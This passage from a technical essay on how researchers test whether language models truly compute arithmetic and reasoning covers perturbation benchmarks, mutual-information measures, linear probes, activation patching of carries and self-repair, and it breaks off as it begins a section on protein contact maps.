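|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ or $b_0$ | 81.1% | 80.6% | 42.0% | 60.3% |
| $a_1$ or $b_1$ | 81.1% | 100% | 42.0% | 100% |

Swapping a tens digit doesn't change the carry, so the model's answer is off by the same amount before and after the swap, and it changes exactly when the correct digit does. The 42% is the same in both rows because a swapped problem is another random problem. Averaged over random swaps, the third score is the model's accuracy.

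The expected-change test pairs each problem with its changed version. Among the problems the model got right before the swap, it also answers correctly after every change to a tens digit, but after only 60% of changes to a units digit. This suggests that the error comes from the units column, which neither an accuracy figure nor a sensitivity map would show.

The same idea works with logits. Suppose the model gives its chosen digit a logit of 5 and the others 0. When 12 becomes 17, the logit of the old answer, the digit 0, falls from 5 to 0, and a map of that logit's change shows a full-sized effect. But the logit of the new correct digit, 7, stays at 0. A second map, showing how much the new correct digit's logit rises, would reveal this without any extra runs, since both runs have already produced all ten logits.

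Bai and colleagues could score their standard model this way on the swaps they have already run. The result would help show whether the model produces the middle digits from a rough estimate of the product's size or from a real but incomplete calculation.

### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts methods from software engineering to test language software. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one place name with another in a review, and expects the same prediction. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction or to a known label.

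Neither kind of test needs the right answer to the original input, because each checks only a relation between two predictions. Multiplication has such relations too. Swapping the two numbers should not change the product, so $f(a, b) = f(b, a)$. Adding 1 to the first number should raise the product by the second, so $f(a+1, b) = f(a, b) + b$. The carry-dropping rule always passes the swap test, because $a_0 b_1 + a_1 b_0$ is the same in either order. But a model that satisfied both relations on every pair could differ from a correct multiplier only by a constant, which one known product would reveal.

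Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, apply the directional idea to existing test collections. Experts edit each test example slightly, usually so that its correct label changes. Other researchers distinguish over-sensitive models, whose output changes when it should not, from under-sensitive ones, whose output stays the same when it should change. In image recognition, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues called the second fault excessive invariance and argued that networks respond too little to relevant changes as well as too much to irrelevant ones. The carry-dropping model has both faults. When a units digit changes, it misses a needed change in 13.6% of swaps and makes an unnecessary one in 5.8%.

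A test that checks for only one fault is easy to pass. A model that gives the same answer to everything never fails an invariance test, and one that picks a random digit changes its answer in 90% of swaps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) therefore makes two versions of each mathematics question, one with a number changed and one paraphrased. It records how often the answer stays the same, which should happen rarely with the changed number and nearly always with the paraphrase.

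The strongest models of 2025 already had little room to improve on reworded mathematics problems. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) compares 130 problems with 520 rewordings that keep the same answer. GPT-5 answered 97.7% of the originals and 96.9% of the rewordings correctly, while a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.8 billion parameters fell from 58.4% to 48.9%.

Many such studies count a "flip" when a model answers the original correctly and the variant wrongly, as *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) defines it. Counting only flips can mislead, because a model that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random would flip on 9% of pairs even if rewording had no effect on its accuracy. It would also go from wrong to right on another 9%, so comparing the two rates shows whether the rewording did any harm.

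### Problems in which the old solution fails

A harder version of the test changes a problem so that the familiar solution no longer works. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection of American competition problems. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two variants of each problem, editing as little as possible while changing the answer. The original method still solves the simple variant but not the hard one.

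One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random, and asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must therefore sit in the middle, so the probability drops to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

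Huang and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 or earlier and also counted the wrong answers that matched the original problem's answer. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant | Hard-variant errors that repeat the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
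| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |

The last column separates errors where the model kept its old answer from errors where it gave a new wrong one. For o1-mini, only 15% of the errors repeat the old answer. In the other 85%, the model gave a new wrong answer, and a plain sensitivity test would have counted nearly all of these as responses to the edit.

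A model can reuse an old method without repeating the old answer, because an old method applied to new numbers usually gives a new answer. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from o1-mini and attributed about 40% to memorisation of some kind, mostly cases where the model used the original method or assumptions without checking that they still held. In one case, the original problem asked for every integer that satisfies an equation, and the variant asked for the smallest. The model correctly found 10 and 13 but reported both.

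The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the hard variants differ from the originals in difficulty as well as in the type of change. That seems right, since the annotators wrote problems that need more advanced techniques, and a model with no memory of the originals would also do worse on them. The repeated answers are better evidence of memorisation, but there are few of them and some may be coincidences.

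Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this difficulty in *Recitation over Reasoning* by keeping the altered problems easy. Their collection has 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on the originals and 23% on the altered problems, and OpenAI's o1 scored 86% and 30%.

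A model might reasonably treat the altered condition as a typo and answer the presumably intended question. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. R1's score rose only to 26%, but o1's reached 41%, so the typo explanation accounts for part of o1's failure. The models did worst on the 32 altered problems with no solution, where none scored above 14% without help. Given the same instruction and one worked example of a problem with no solution, GPT-4.5 got 58% of them right and R1 got 11%. These scores don't distinguish a repeated answer from a new wrong one, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

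### When the replacement changes the difficulty

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, uses milder changes. It turns 100 primary-school word problems into templates and generates 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning. It also tests versions with irrelevant clauses added, where the right answer stays the same and any change in the answer is an error.

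Later work weakened the evidence from the new names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the experiment with 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty among the 100 problems. Only 8 models showed a significant change, and for 5 of them the change was no longer significant under any of four alternative prompt formats. The generated problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder whether or not a model understands the problem.

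With only 100 underlying problems, a lack of significance doesn't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected. But the point about number size applies to any swap test. Replacing a 0 with a 7 in a multiplication problem creates carries, so if accuracy falls, the cause may be the harder arithmetic rather than the change itself. Swapping in both directions removes this bias, because each swap that makes a problem harder is matched by one that makes it easier.

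Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, change what the problem asks for. They hide one number, supply the original answer and ask for the hidden number. If the original problem had 12 boxes of 34 pens and asked for the total, the reversed one would give a total of 408 pens and ask for the number of boxes. The right answer is known in advance because it was in the original text. (A second language model checks that the new problem has a unique solution and doesn't give it away.)

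Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, and the reversal raised some scores and lowered others. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 57% to 38%. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 5% to 37%. The researchers suggest that low starting scores and small test sets partly explain such gains. Another likely reason is that the hidden numbers are often small and easy to guess, whereas AIME answers run up to 999. Models whose overall accuracy hardly changed often solved a different set of problems after the reversal. Models sometimes gave the original answer to the reversed problem, even though that answer was now printed in the question.

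### Famous puzzles

Models most often fail to change their answer when a puzzle has a well-known solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the classics and much worse on the variants. Most errors on the variants came from stock solutions and needless elaboration. In *MATH-Perturb*, by contrast, most wrong answers were new. A likely reason is that models memorize the answers to famous puzzles but learn methods from competition problems.

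More recent models still make this mistake. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better to switch. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a version in which switching is wrong, but several models still recommended switching. Across the paper's altered problems, the weakest models were those that didn't reason in writing before answering, including GLM 5 and Grok 4.

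*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) mixes genuine riddles with altered ones that call for a literal reading. Average accuracy ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini switched to literal reasoning on most of the altered riddles, but each of the other eight models still treated more than a third of them as genuine riddles. Given the first 40% of each riddle, models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, so many were probably in their training data. Gemini's lead suggests that this weakness can shrink quickly, and newer models than Gemini 3.1 Pro are now available.

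Models don't always favor the original solution to a puzzle that has been changed. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removes clues from logic puzzles that have a single solution, so that other solutions become valid alongside the original. Three open models gave the original solution about as often as a forecast based on simple search procedures, with differences between −0.05 and +0.60 percentage points and an uncertainty of about five or six points either way. Nobody knows whether the models had seen the puzzles in training, and if they hadn't, they couldn't have learned to favor the original solutions.

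### A second standard: the statistics of the data

An expected-change test needs a rule for working out the new answer. When there are only examples, an experimenter can ask instead whether the model's outputs are related to each input as strongly as the correct answers are. One measure of this relation is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, and it is zero if the two are independent.

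An output can depend on an input and still have zero mutual information with it. Let $x$ and $y$ be random digits. For any $x$, the last digit of $x + y$ is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, so its mutual information with $x$ is zero. Yet changing $x$ alone always changes the last digit. The relation appears only once we know whether the sum produced a carry, because the last digit is smaller than $x$ if it did and at least $x$ if it didn't. The conditional mutual information given the carry, which averages the values for sums with and without one, is 0.42 bits.

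Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, used this measure to follow small transformers as they learned to add four numbers between 0 and 999. They prove that a single operand digit has no mutual information with the hundreds, tens or units digit of the sum. The main single-digit relation in the raw data is between an operand's hundreds digit and the sum's thousands digit. For each lower digit of the sum, a relation appears after conditioning on the carry out of its column.

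During training, the researchers repeatedly computed the same quantities from the model's predicted probabilities instead of the correct answers, and compared them with the data's own values. For simplicity, they calculated each column's carry without counting any carry from the column to its right. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even when it wrote the units digit first. Each sharp fall in a digit's training loss coincided with a change in the measure for that digit. The researchers conclude that the model first learns whatever relation is visible in the data, which makes further relations available.

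They tested this idea by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on the lower digits then stayed close to chance for hundreds of thousands of training steps. Random answers might have disrupted training in general, so in another run they kept the correct answers but gave the model no training signal for the thousands digit. Error on the lower digits again stayed at about 90%, which is chance. This is good evidence that learning the top digit helped the model learn the others, at least in this task. On multiplying a long number by a single digit, the models learned the digits from both ends, as Bai and colleagues' standard model did.

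If a model is always right, its output must share as much information with each input as the correct answer does, so a value that is clearly too high or too low is evidence of an error. In the tens column of an addition, for example, the correct digit shares 0.33 bits with an operand's tens digit, conditioned on the carry out of that column. If a model ignored the carry from the units, its digit would share 0.42 bits under the same condition, because it would lack the variation that the incoming carry adds.

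Matching the data's mutual information is only weak evidence that a model's output changes in the right way. Relabelling the answers, for example by adding 1 to every digit, leaves the mutual information unchanged but makes every answer wrong. A less contrived example is a model that adds two digits but uses $y$ only to determine whether there is a carry, then spreads its probability evenly over the last digits that are still possible. Its conditional mutual information with $x$ exactly equals the data's, but sampling from its probabilities gives the right digit only 19% of the time. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues also caution that their measurements don't directly identify how the model represents the carry.

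The same study includes an expected-change test that reveals details averages can hide. The model compares two four-digit numbers and outputs ">", "<" or "=". The researchers tested it on pairs made by taking two equal numbers and changing one digit in one of them. The model soon learned to compare thousands digits. It got worse at this around step 200, as it learned to output "=" when the other digits matched, and later recovered. Tests on ordinary pairs didn't show a clear order of learning.

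Another experiment added one to six clauses to word problems. Each clause should raise the total by a known amount. All ten open models became less accurate as the number of clauses grew, often because they left out a term or counted it twice.

### When the right answer is in doubt

An expected-change test is reliable only if its answer key is correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flawed problems or grading in all of them, which made the models look substantially worse than they were. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right answer within four attempts more than 90% of the time on every benchmark. Altering a problem can introduce more such errors, because someone has to work out a new answer and make sure there is only one.

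Sometimes there is no agreement on how the output should change. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, for a total of 623 pounds. The altered problem adds that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds, although the first sentence implies 498. In ten attempts each, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its total to 622 every time, GPT-5.5 nine times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. All three noticed the contradiction. A tester who regards the added sentence as a correction would score Gemini highest, and one who regards it as a distraction would score Claude highest. Of the three scores, only the first, whether the output changed, doesn't depend on this choice.

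Even with a perfect answer key, passing a test on a sample of swaps is evidence only about those swaps and similar ones. A model with a rare fault can still pass unless the experimenter tests every problem.

Even if the output changed correctly after every swap, this would not show how the model gets its answers. It could sum columns of digit products, add the first number to itself repeatedly, or look up stored results for parts of the problem, and the outputs would be identical. When a model writes out its working, a reader can check it for shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) does this by having a calibrated judge assess 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The multiplication models do not write out their working, so telling these methods apart requires changing something inside the network and predicting the result.

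## What do tests inside the model add?

Suppose one program multiplies column by column and another looks up its answers in a stored table. If both are right on every four-digit problem, swapping inputs can distinguish them only on longer numbers, which the table doesn't cover.

An experimenter can tell the two programs apart using only the four-digit problems by changing a value inside them. On 17 × 34, the first program carries a 2 into the tens column, which then adds up to 27. If the experimenter changes that 2 to a 3, the column adds up to 28 and the tens digit becomes 8 instead of 7. The second program never stores a carry, so it has none to change. Swapping inputs can't replace this test, because 7 × 4 always carries 2.

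In a neural network, the experimenter first has to find the carry, if there is one. A transformer's internal state at each position is a list of unlabeled numbers, often hundreds of them.

### Reading the column value from the internal state

Bai and colleagues looked for the column value $\hat{c}_k$, which determines both the answer digit and the next carry. They used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. They took the state at the position where the model predicts $c_k$, in the middle of the second layer, and fitted the weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ so that

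$$\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} \approx \hat{c}_k$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the state. They fitted separate weights for each $k$ from 2 to 6, in both the ICoT model and the standard model. The average error was much lower in the ICoT model, and the researchers count this as further evidence that it had learned the long-range dependencies.

How much a low error proves depends on how low it is. On random four-digit problems, a probe that always guessed the average value of $\hat{c}_3$ would be off by about 34. It could do much better without the network having multiplied anything. The best linear approximation to the product of two random digits is

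$$ab \approx 4.5a + 4.5b - 20.25$$

This formula gives 29.25 for 7 × 4 and 2.25 for 2 × 3. It's crude, but it accounts for 83% of the variance in the products. If a state merely held all the operand digits in a form that a weighted sum can read, a probe could still predict $\hat{c}_3$ with an average error of about 13. An error clearly below 13 would show that the network had combined the digits in a way that no weighted sum can. The error would have to be below about 0.5 to determine the answer digit. A more demanding probe would predict only the part of each product that the linear formula misses.

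A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. Alongside probes that predict a word's part of speech, they trained the same kind of probe to predict a random label assigned to each word in the vocabulary. Random labels are unrelated to anything the network learned, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, the 97% would be weak evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

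The comparison with the standard model serves as a similar control in Bai and colleagues' study. Both models have states of the same size, but the same kind of probe does much worse on one of them, so the probe's own flexibility can't explain the result.

But neither control shows that the model uses the information the probe recovers. For example, a network that takes two digits, $x$ and $y$, and outputs a copy of $y$ might still contain $x$ in its internal state. A probe could recover $x$ perfectly, even though no later component reads it and swapping $x$ never changes the output.

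### Following the digits through attention

An attention head gives each position up to the current one a weight and brings back a weighted average of what it finds there. These weights show where information could have come from. Bai and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 problems and found that each first-layer head in the ICoT model attends to just two digits, one from each operand. The result stays at the position where the head ran, and the second layer collects it from there later. When the model predicts $c_2$, the second layer reads from these positions, among others:

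| Position that the second layer reads | Digit pairs that the first layer brought there |
|---|---|
| $b_0$ | $a_2$ and $b_0$ |
| $b_2$ | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ |
| $c_0$ | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ |

The first three pairs belong to column 2, and the last two supply most of the carry from column 1. This is much more specific than a sensitivity map, which can show that $c_2$ responds to $a_0$ but not that the model paired $a_0$ with $b_2$ to compute it.

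The pattern shows which digits arrive together, but not what the model does with them. Bai and colleagues write the output of a head that splits its attention between two digits as

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where $A_i$ and $B_j$ are lists of numbers standing for the two digits and $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the first. They describe these sums as the way the heads implement digit products. With a fixed $\alpha$, though, the formula only adds. It can hold both digits, as the linear approximation does, but a later nonlinear step has to multiply them, and the attention weights don't show where that happens.

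The ICoT model also arranges the ten digits in a regular way. In its final state they form a prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on a parallel one. To measure this regularity, the researchers fitted six simple functions of the digit: a constant, sine and cosine waves that repeat every ten and every five digits, and a term that alternates between even and odd. The typical fit ($R^2$) was 0.84 for the digit embeddings, 0.95 for weights in the last layer and 0.99 for the final state. Six such functions would fit ten random numbers with an average $R^2$ of about 0.56, so the final state is very regular and the embeddings are less so. The researchers also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining frequencies, but this was guaranteed because the full set has ten functions, which can fit any ten numbers exactly.

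A plot of the standard model's final state showed no obvious pattern. A circular arrangement that repeats every ten numbers would suit arithmetic in which 0 follows 9, but finding one doesn't establish that the model uses it to calculate.

### Does repairing the model confirm the diagnosis?

If the standard model fails because it never forms the column values, training it to form them should help. Bai and colleagues tried this by attaching a linear probe to two attention heads in the second layer and making the probe's error part of the training loss:

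$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat{c}_k\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on the answer, $z_k^h$ is the column value that the probe reads from head $h$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the extra term. A two-layer model trained this way reached 99% accuracy without training on written intermediate steps. It learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, as the standard model had, then worked inwards and learned $c_5$ last.

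In its account of the study for general readers, the University of Chicago presents this as a check on the diagnosis, because the right training signal should fix the trouble with long-range dependencies if it came from a missing inductive bias (a built-in push towards one kind of solution). The result fits that prediction, but other diagnoses predict the same improvement. The result also shows that two layers and direct answers are enough, without the written steps that the ICoT model trained on.

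The extra term gives the model information that the ordinary answers lack. For the tens column of 17 × 34, the answer supplies only the 7, while the extra target is 27, which includes the carry of 2. The extra term also gives partial credit, since an estimate of 26 is off by only one, whereas the ordinary loss treats a 6 as no closer to 7 than a 2. The final digits might therefore give the standard model too little information about carries, which would explain both its failure and its missing dependencies.

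Comparison runs could narrow this down. One could supply the column sum without the carry, and another could supply $\hat{c}_k$ only for the first few columns. If a quite different target helped just as much, the benefit would have less to do with the column value itself. The better results with spaces between the digits also count against a single remedy, because Satariyan and colleagues gave their models no extra target at all. (Their networks were deeper and had more training data, but the same network without spaces still failed.)

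The repaired model is also a real case of two models giving similar answers with different internals. Like the ICoT model, it gathers digit pairs in the first layer. But one of its second-layer heads also attends to all the digits needed for $c_k$ at once, which Bai and colleagues did not see in the ICoT model. The two models have accuracies of 99% and 100%, so they must respond correctly to nearly all the same swaps, and their correct answers reveal almost nothing about this difference.

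### Copying a carry from one problem to another

Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal state. The experimenter runs the model on a source problem and saves one state, then runs it on a target problem and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. The later layers then finish the calculation. An experimenter with a theory about what the state contains can predict the new answer.

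Satariyan and colleagues did this with the models they had trained on spaced digits. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so the model computes each answer digit at the space just before that digit. The researchers call this space the digit's prediction slot.

They first plotted the states in the slot for $c_3$. Their model has six layers, or blocks, which they number 0 to 5. After block 3 the states lay on a ring, ordered by the carry coming into column 3, which can be as high as 26. After block 5 they were grouped by answer digit instead. This looks like a model that first works out the carry and then turns it into a digit. (A linear probe restricted to the plane of such a ring would have trouble, because almost every value of a weighted sum occurs at two places on a circle. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.)

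The patching experiment pairs problems whose digit products in a column have the same sum but whose incoming carries differ. Here is one such pair for column 3, with the thousands digit as $c_3$:

| | Target problem | Source problem |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1,666 × 1,655 | 5,444 × 5,445 |
| Product | 2,757,230 | 29,642,580 |
| Sum of digit products in column 3 | 77 | 77 |
| Incoming carry | 10 | 5 |
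| Column value $\hat{c}_3$ | 87 | 82 |
| Answer digit $c_3$ | 7 | 2 |

The experimenter copies the source's state from the slot into the run on the target problem. If the state holds the carry, the model should now work with a carry of 5 instead of 10, and its digit should become

$$\left(\text{old digit} - \text{carry difference}\right) \bmod 10 = (7 - 5) \bmod 10 = 2$$

If the model doesn't use that state, the digit should stay at 7.

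For a source carry of 5 and a target carry of 10, patching any single position after block 0 or block 1 produced the predicted digit in at most 11% of cases. Patching the slot for $c_3$ did so in 46% of cases after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4, while patching any other position after these blocks had almost no effect. Patching after block 5 would be uninformative, because the state there directly determines the output.

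A wrong digit could also result from general disruption, so Satariyan and colleagues varied the difference between the carries. With column 3's slot patched up to block 4, the digit moved by the predicted amount in 95–100% of cases for every difference they tried, averaged over two trained models. Arbitrary damage would be unlikely to shift the digit by 3 when the carries differ by 3 and by 7 when they differ by 7. A difference of 10 is uninformative because it leaves the last digit unchanged. This test checks for an expected change, like the earlier input tests, but changes a single internal state. Its percentages aren't directly comparable with the 84%, because the researchers measured the shift from the digit before patching, whereas the 84% counts only arithmetically correct results.

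The scoring requires matched column sums. In a test on column 4, the researchers replaced the state at every block with the average state of a group of unmatched source problems. The model then gave the predicted digit in about 10% of cases, the rate expected by chance, compared with 85–95% for matched pairs. The average state pushes the model towards the same digit for every target problem, while the predicted digit depends on the target's own column sum.

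But matching also limits the conclusion. Because both problems have a column sum of 77, the predicted digit is always the source problem's own digit. The patch would therefore succeed equally well if the slot held the column value, 82, or even the finished digit, 2. Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the carry from the column value, and suggest using pairs whose column sums differ modulo 10. For example, the source could have a sum of 80 and a carry of 5, while the target's sum stayed at 77. If the slot held only the carry, the target's digit should become 2, the last digit of 77 + 5. If it held the column value, 85, the digit should become 5. The ring's order after block 3 suggests that the state contains the carry, but doesn't show what the later blocks use.

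The results were weaker in columns 4 to 6, where patching the slot shifted the digit only partly. In column 4, patching the digit's own slot had no effect up to block 3. Patching the slot of the neighbouring digit, $c_5$, worked better, succeeding 36–39% of the time after blocks 2 and 3. These models write the highest digit first, so the slot for $c_5$ comes earlier in the sequence, and computing $c_5$ also requires the carry into column 4. The researchers infer that the model assembles the carry in the $c_5$ slot and passes it to the slot for $c_4$. They haven't identified the attention heads that would do this.

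The model's remaining mistakes also point towards carries. They were mostly in $c_3$ and $c_4$, and almost always off by one. A carry that is off by one would cause this, but so would a small error in the circular arrangement of the digits, where consecutive digits lie next to each other.

### Large internal changes and important ones

An experimenter can also swap an input and measure how much each internal state changes, without copying any states. This shows which states are sensitive to the input, but a large change is not necessarily an important one, and the same is true of changes in the output.

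*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in language models whose answers to school maths problems went wrong after typos and similar damage to the text. For each layer, the researchers measured how much the damage changed the direction of the average state. They then patched in the state from the undamaged text and counted how many wrong answers became right. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, patching tended to help least in the layers that changed most, with correlations from −0.72 to −0.88.

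This may be partly due to how patching works. Restoring an early state lets all the later layers run on clean information, while restoring a late one leaves few layers to correct the error. In Llama-3, the damage also grew from layer to layer, so patching would help less as the damage increased. Growing damage doesn't explain the result in Phi-3.5, where patching also worked best in the early layers but the changes were large there and then shrank.

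The evidence is thin. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, had a positive correlation of 0.39, but the researchers set it aside because patching every layer at once repaired only 60% of its failures. A sound procedure should repair nearly all of them, so this check is worth running before any patching experiment. Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 passed it, with 100% and 90% of their failures repaired.

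Labiosa and colleagues also trained small add-on modules, called adapters, in a few layers at a time to repair the damage. Adapters in the early layers, where patching had worked, slightly lowered accuracy, and those in the early-middle and middle layers lowered it more. In Qwen2.5-7B, adapters in one group of layers lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, while those in the deepest group raised it by 0.3. An early adapter changes everything computed after it, even on undamaged text. Patching shows where the right state would help, but an adapter has to produce that state from damaged input without disrupting other computations.

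The direction of a change to a model's internal state can matter far more than its size. Suppose the state has two numbers and the model's answer depends only on the second. Adding (3, 1) and adding (3, −1) are changes of equal size, but they have opposite effects on the answer. Adding (10, 0) is a much larger change and has no effect.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original form but wrongly after rewording. In 72 such cases, they took the model's internal state at the end of the reworded question, late in the network, and moved it halfway towards the corresponding state from the original question. This restored the right answer in 51.4% of cases. Changes of the same size in random directions did so in 2.78%, and random changes at right angles to the useful direction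 did so in 1.56%.

The useful direction comes from a run in which the model answered correctly, so it might only carry the letter of the right option. To check this, Hu and colleagues ran a later experiment on other questions, comparing each question's own direction with directions from different questions that had the same correct letter. The question's own direction corrected 16 of 37 failures. Same-letter directions corrected the answer in 10 of 148 attempts and random directions in none of 148, so most of the benefit must come from something more specific than the letter.

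Their results also show why patching one state doesn't fully undo the change to the input. In a larger set of 187 failures, entirely replacing the late state with the one from the original question repaired 81%. The other states still came from the reworded text, and the remaining layers could use them.

### Moving a word to another grammatical role

Patching needs a second input whose state already has the desired content. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead calculate the edit from a theory of how the network builds its states. They propose that a state is approximately a sum of pairs, each combining a word with its role:

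$$E \approx W\left(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\right) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a list of numbers for a word, $\mathbf{r}_i$ is a list for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The matrix $W$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ convert the sum into the format of the network's states. The researchers fit all these numbers so that the formula reproduces those states as closely as possible.

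The formula lets an experimenter change one word's role and nothing else. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", "polite" describes the object. The experimenter subtracts the term for "polite" in that role and adds the term for "polite" describing the subject. A model whose task is to put the sentence into the present tense should then answer "The polite economists stop the tourists", even though its input still describes the tourists as polite.

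In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, edits that moved adjectives in this task produced exactly the predicted sentence 98% of the time. Edits that moved relative clauses worked 96% of the time, even when a verb inside the clause had to change from singular to plural. Across 31 kinds of edit in language, logic, code and arithmetic, the average success rate was 90%. One arithmetic edit changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of that kind worked 98% of the time.

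Edits based on a word's position in the sequence rather than its grammatical role mostly failed, so word order alone doesn't explain the result. McCoy and colleagues also left certain combinations of word and role out of the fitting and tested whether the formula could still represent them. It did substantially better than a model without reusable roles could in every task except arithmetic. The evidence that words and roles are separate parts is therefore weakest for arithmetic, the task closest to multiplication.

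These edits don't pinpoint where the model uses the information. When the researchers changed a word's role, they edited every state that should differ according to the formula, across many tokens and layers. Editing only the moved word's states worked much less well. When they instead replaced one word with another, editing only that word's states worked almost as well as editing all of them. Editing all the states that should differ comes close to giving the network the internal states of a different sentence, and any network that handles that sentence correctly should then give the matching answer. The experiment's contribution is showing that a single formula can produce those states. Satariyan and colleagues' patch reveals less about how a state is built, but it ties the effect in column 3 to one position.

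### When the network compensates

An intervention can also have too small an effect because the rest of the network compensates for it, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one attention head normally adds 5 to the logit of the right answer, and a second head adds 5 only if the first has not. Disabling the first head leaves the logit unchanged, even though that head normally supplies the entire 5.

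In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They identified the attention heads that copied the name into the answer, but when they disabled those heads, others took over much of the copying. These backup heads had contributed little before, so measuring each head's contribution in the intact network would have missed their importance.

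The problem resembles the three mentions of "Monday", where changing any one leaves the answer the same. Unlike those mentions, which are all present from the start, a backup head changes what it does in response to the intervention. An experimenter can measure this response by disabling the first head twice, once letting the later components react and once holding them at their outputs from the original run. In the two-head example, the logit stays the same in the first test and falls by 5 in the second, so the compensation adds 5 to the logit.

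Later layers can also undo a patch without any special backup. If the model passes the carry for column 4 along from the neighbouring slot, a new carry patched into column 4's own slot too early will not last, because the next block brings in the original one. This would explain why Satariyan and colleagues saw no effect from patching that slot up to block 3. If this explanation is right, patching both slots together should produce the predicted digit more often than the 36–39% they got from the neighbouring slot alone.

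## What happens when sensitivity maps are checked against measured facts?

In multiplication, the rule determines which cells of a sensitivity map should be strong. In biology, researchers run the same swap test on models trained only on protein or DNA sequences. Laboratory measurements show which parts of many of these molecules touch, so researchers can check the maps against physical facts that the models were not given.

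### Why touching positions evolve together

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the twenty common kinds has its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string. Ubiquitin, a small protein found in human cells, is 76 letters long. It folds into a compact shape that brings distant parts of the chain together. Two positions are in contact if they lie within a set distance of each other in the folded protein, often 8 ångströms (less than a billionth of a metre).

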